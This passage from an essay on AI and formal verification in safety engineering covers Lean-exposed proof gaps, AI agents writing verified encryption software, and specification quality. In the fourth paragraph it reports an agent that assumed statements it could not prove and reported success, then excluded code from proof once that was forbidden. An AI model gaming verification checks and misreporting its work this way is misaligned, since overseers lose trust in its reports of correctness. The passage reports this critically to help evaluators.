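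The project also exposed errors in the published proof, with 34 noteworthy deviations to resolve and many minor errors such as misprints and dropped hypotheses. Some of these dropped hypotheses, or unstated assumptions, had remained in a literature that specialists had studied for decades. Lean exposes such a gap because the proof fails without the missing condition. It can also expose a gap in a composition proof where one component needs something that no contract provides.

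Safety engineers start from a weaker position than Axiom did, because mathematicians had long agreed on what the classification theorem states, while a safety team has to choose its own theorem. A checker also cannot detect that a road slopes if the model contains only level roads.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, a project closer to safety engineering, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and secure network connections. The tools proved all 49,280 required statements, but for most modules these proofs showed only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows, not that the module computed the right result.

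One program had to derive encryption keys from several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of the values. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange with an independent program, but the first encrypted message failed. No requirement had specified the order, so no proof covered it. Another routine was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. It passed the proofs and that version's standard tests, but tests for the larger versions exposed the fault.

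The agents also took shortcuts. When one could not prove some statements, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. In contract terms, it had added assumptions that nobody discharged. When Philipp prohibited this, the agent instead excluded code from the proof in many places. Exclusion is sometimes legitimate, so a person had to review each use. An evaluator should ask for an automatically generated list of every assumed statement and every excluded part.

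For one encryption scheme, a person still spent only about six hours supervising the agent, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer on a comparable implementation and proof. Allowing for review and preparation, Philipp estimates that the agent reduced human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, though this is based on a single comparison.

Better specifications can improve the code as well as the proof. *SWE-Proof* (2026) wrote a formal specification for each of 500 real software problems. A quarter of the AI-written repairs that passed the ordinary tests had counterexamples. A structured description in English did not fix this, but a correct formal specification raised the share of problems the model solved from 85% to 95%. But *AuXSpec* (2026) describes writing a correct specification as a barrier that matters more as AI gets better at code and proofs.

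AI can draft specifications too, but a checker cannot certify that a draft expresses what people meant. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a specification can be free of syntax and type errors and still state the wrong relation. Trying the specification on examples helps catch such mistakes. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark in which running specifications exposed errors that a language model judge had missed. For the braking controller, the examples could include a stop on a downhill slope and one with two missing reports.

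When proofs take little effort to produce, evaluators can run some checks that would otherwise be too much work. A team can remove each assumption in turn and ask an agent to prove the theorem again, which may show that the assumption was unnecessary. The team can also prove that the specification rejects a list of known bad designs, or rerun every proof after each software update. Donaldson expects AI to help with proof repair in particular, but is less sure that it will help model checkers handle very large state spaces, because a language model cannot make a system's state space smaller.

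He also expects that fewer people will acquire deep expertise while many more learn enough to use the tools. That could leave a shortage of reviewers who notice a badly chosen definition as the number of proofs rises. Some evidence will still take as much work to gather as before. If the braking proof assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², somebody has to load the vehicle, take it to a track and measure how quickly it stops.
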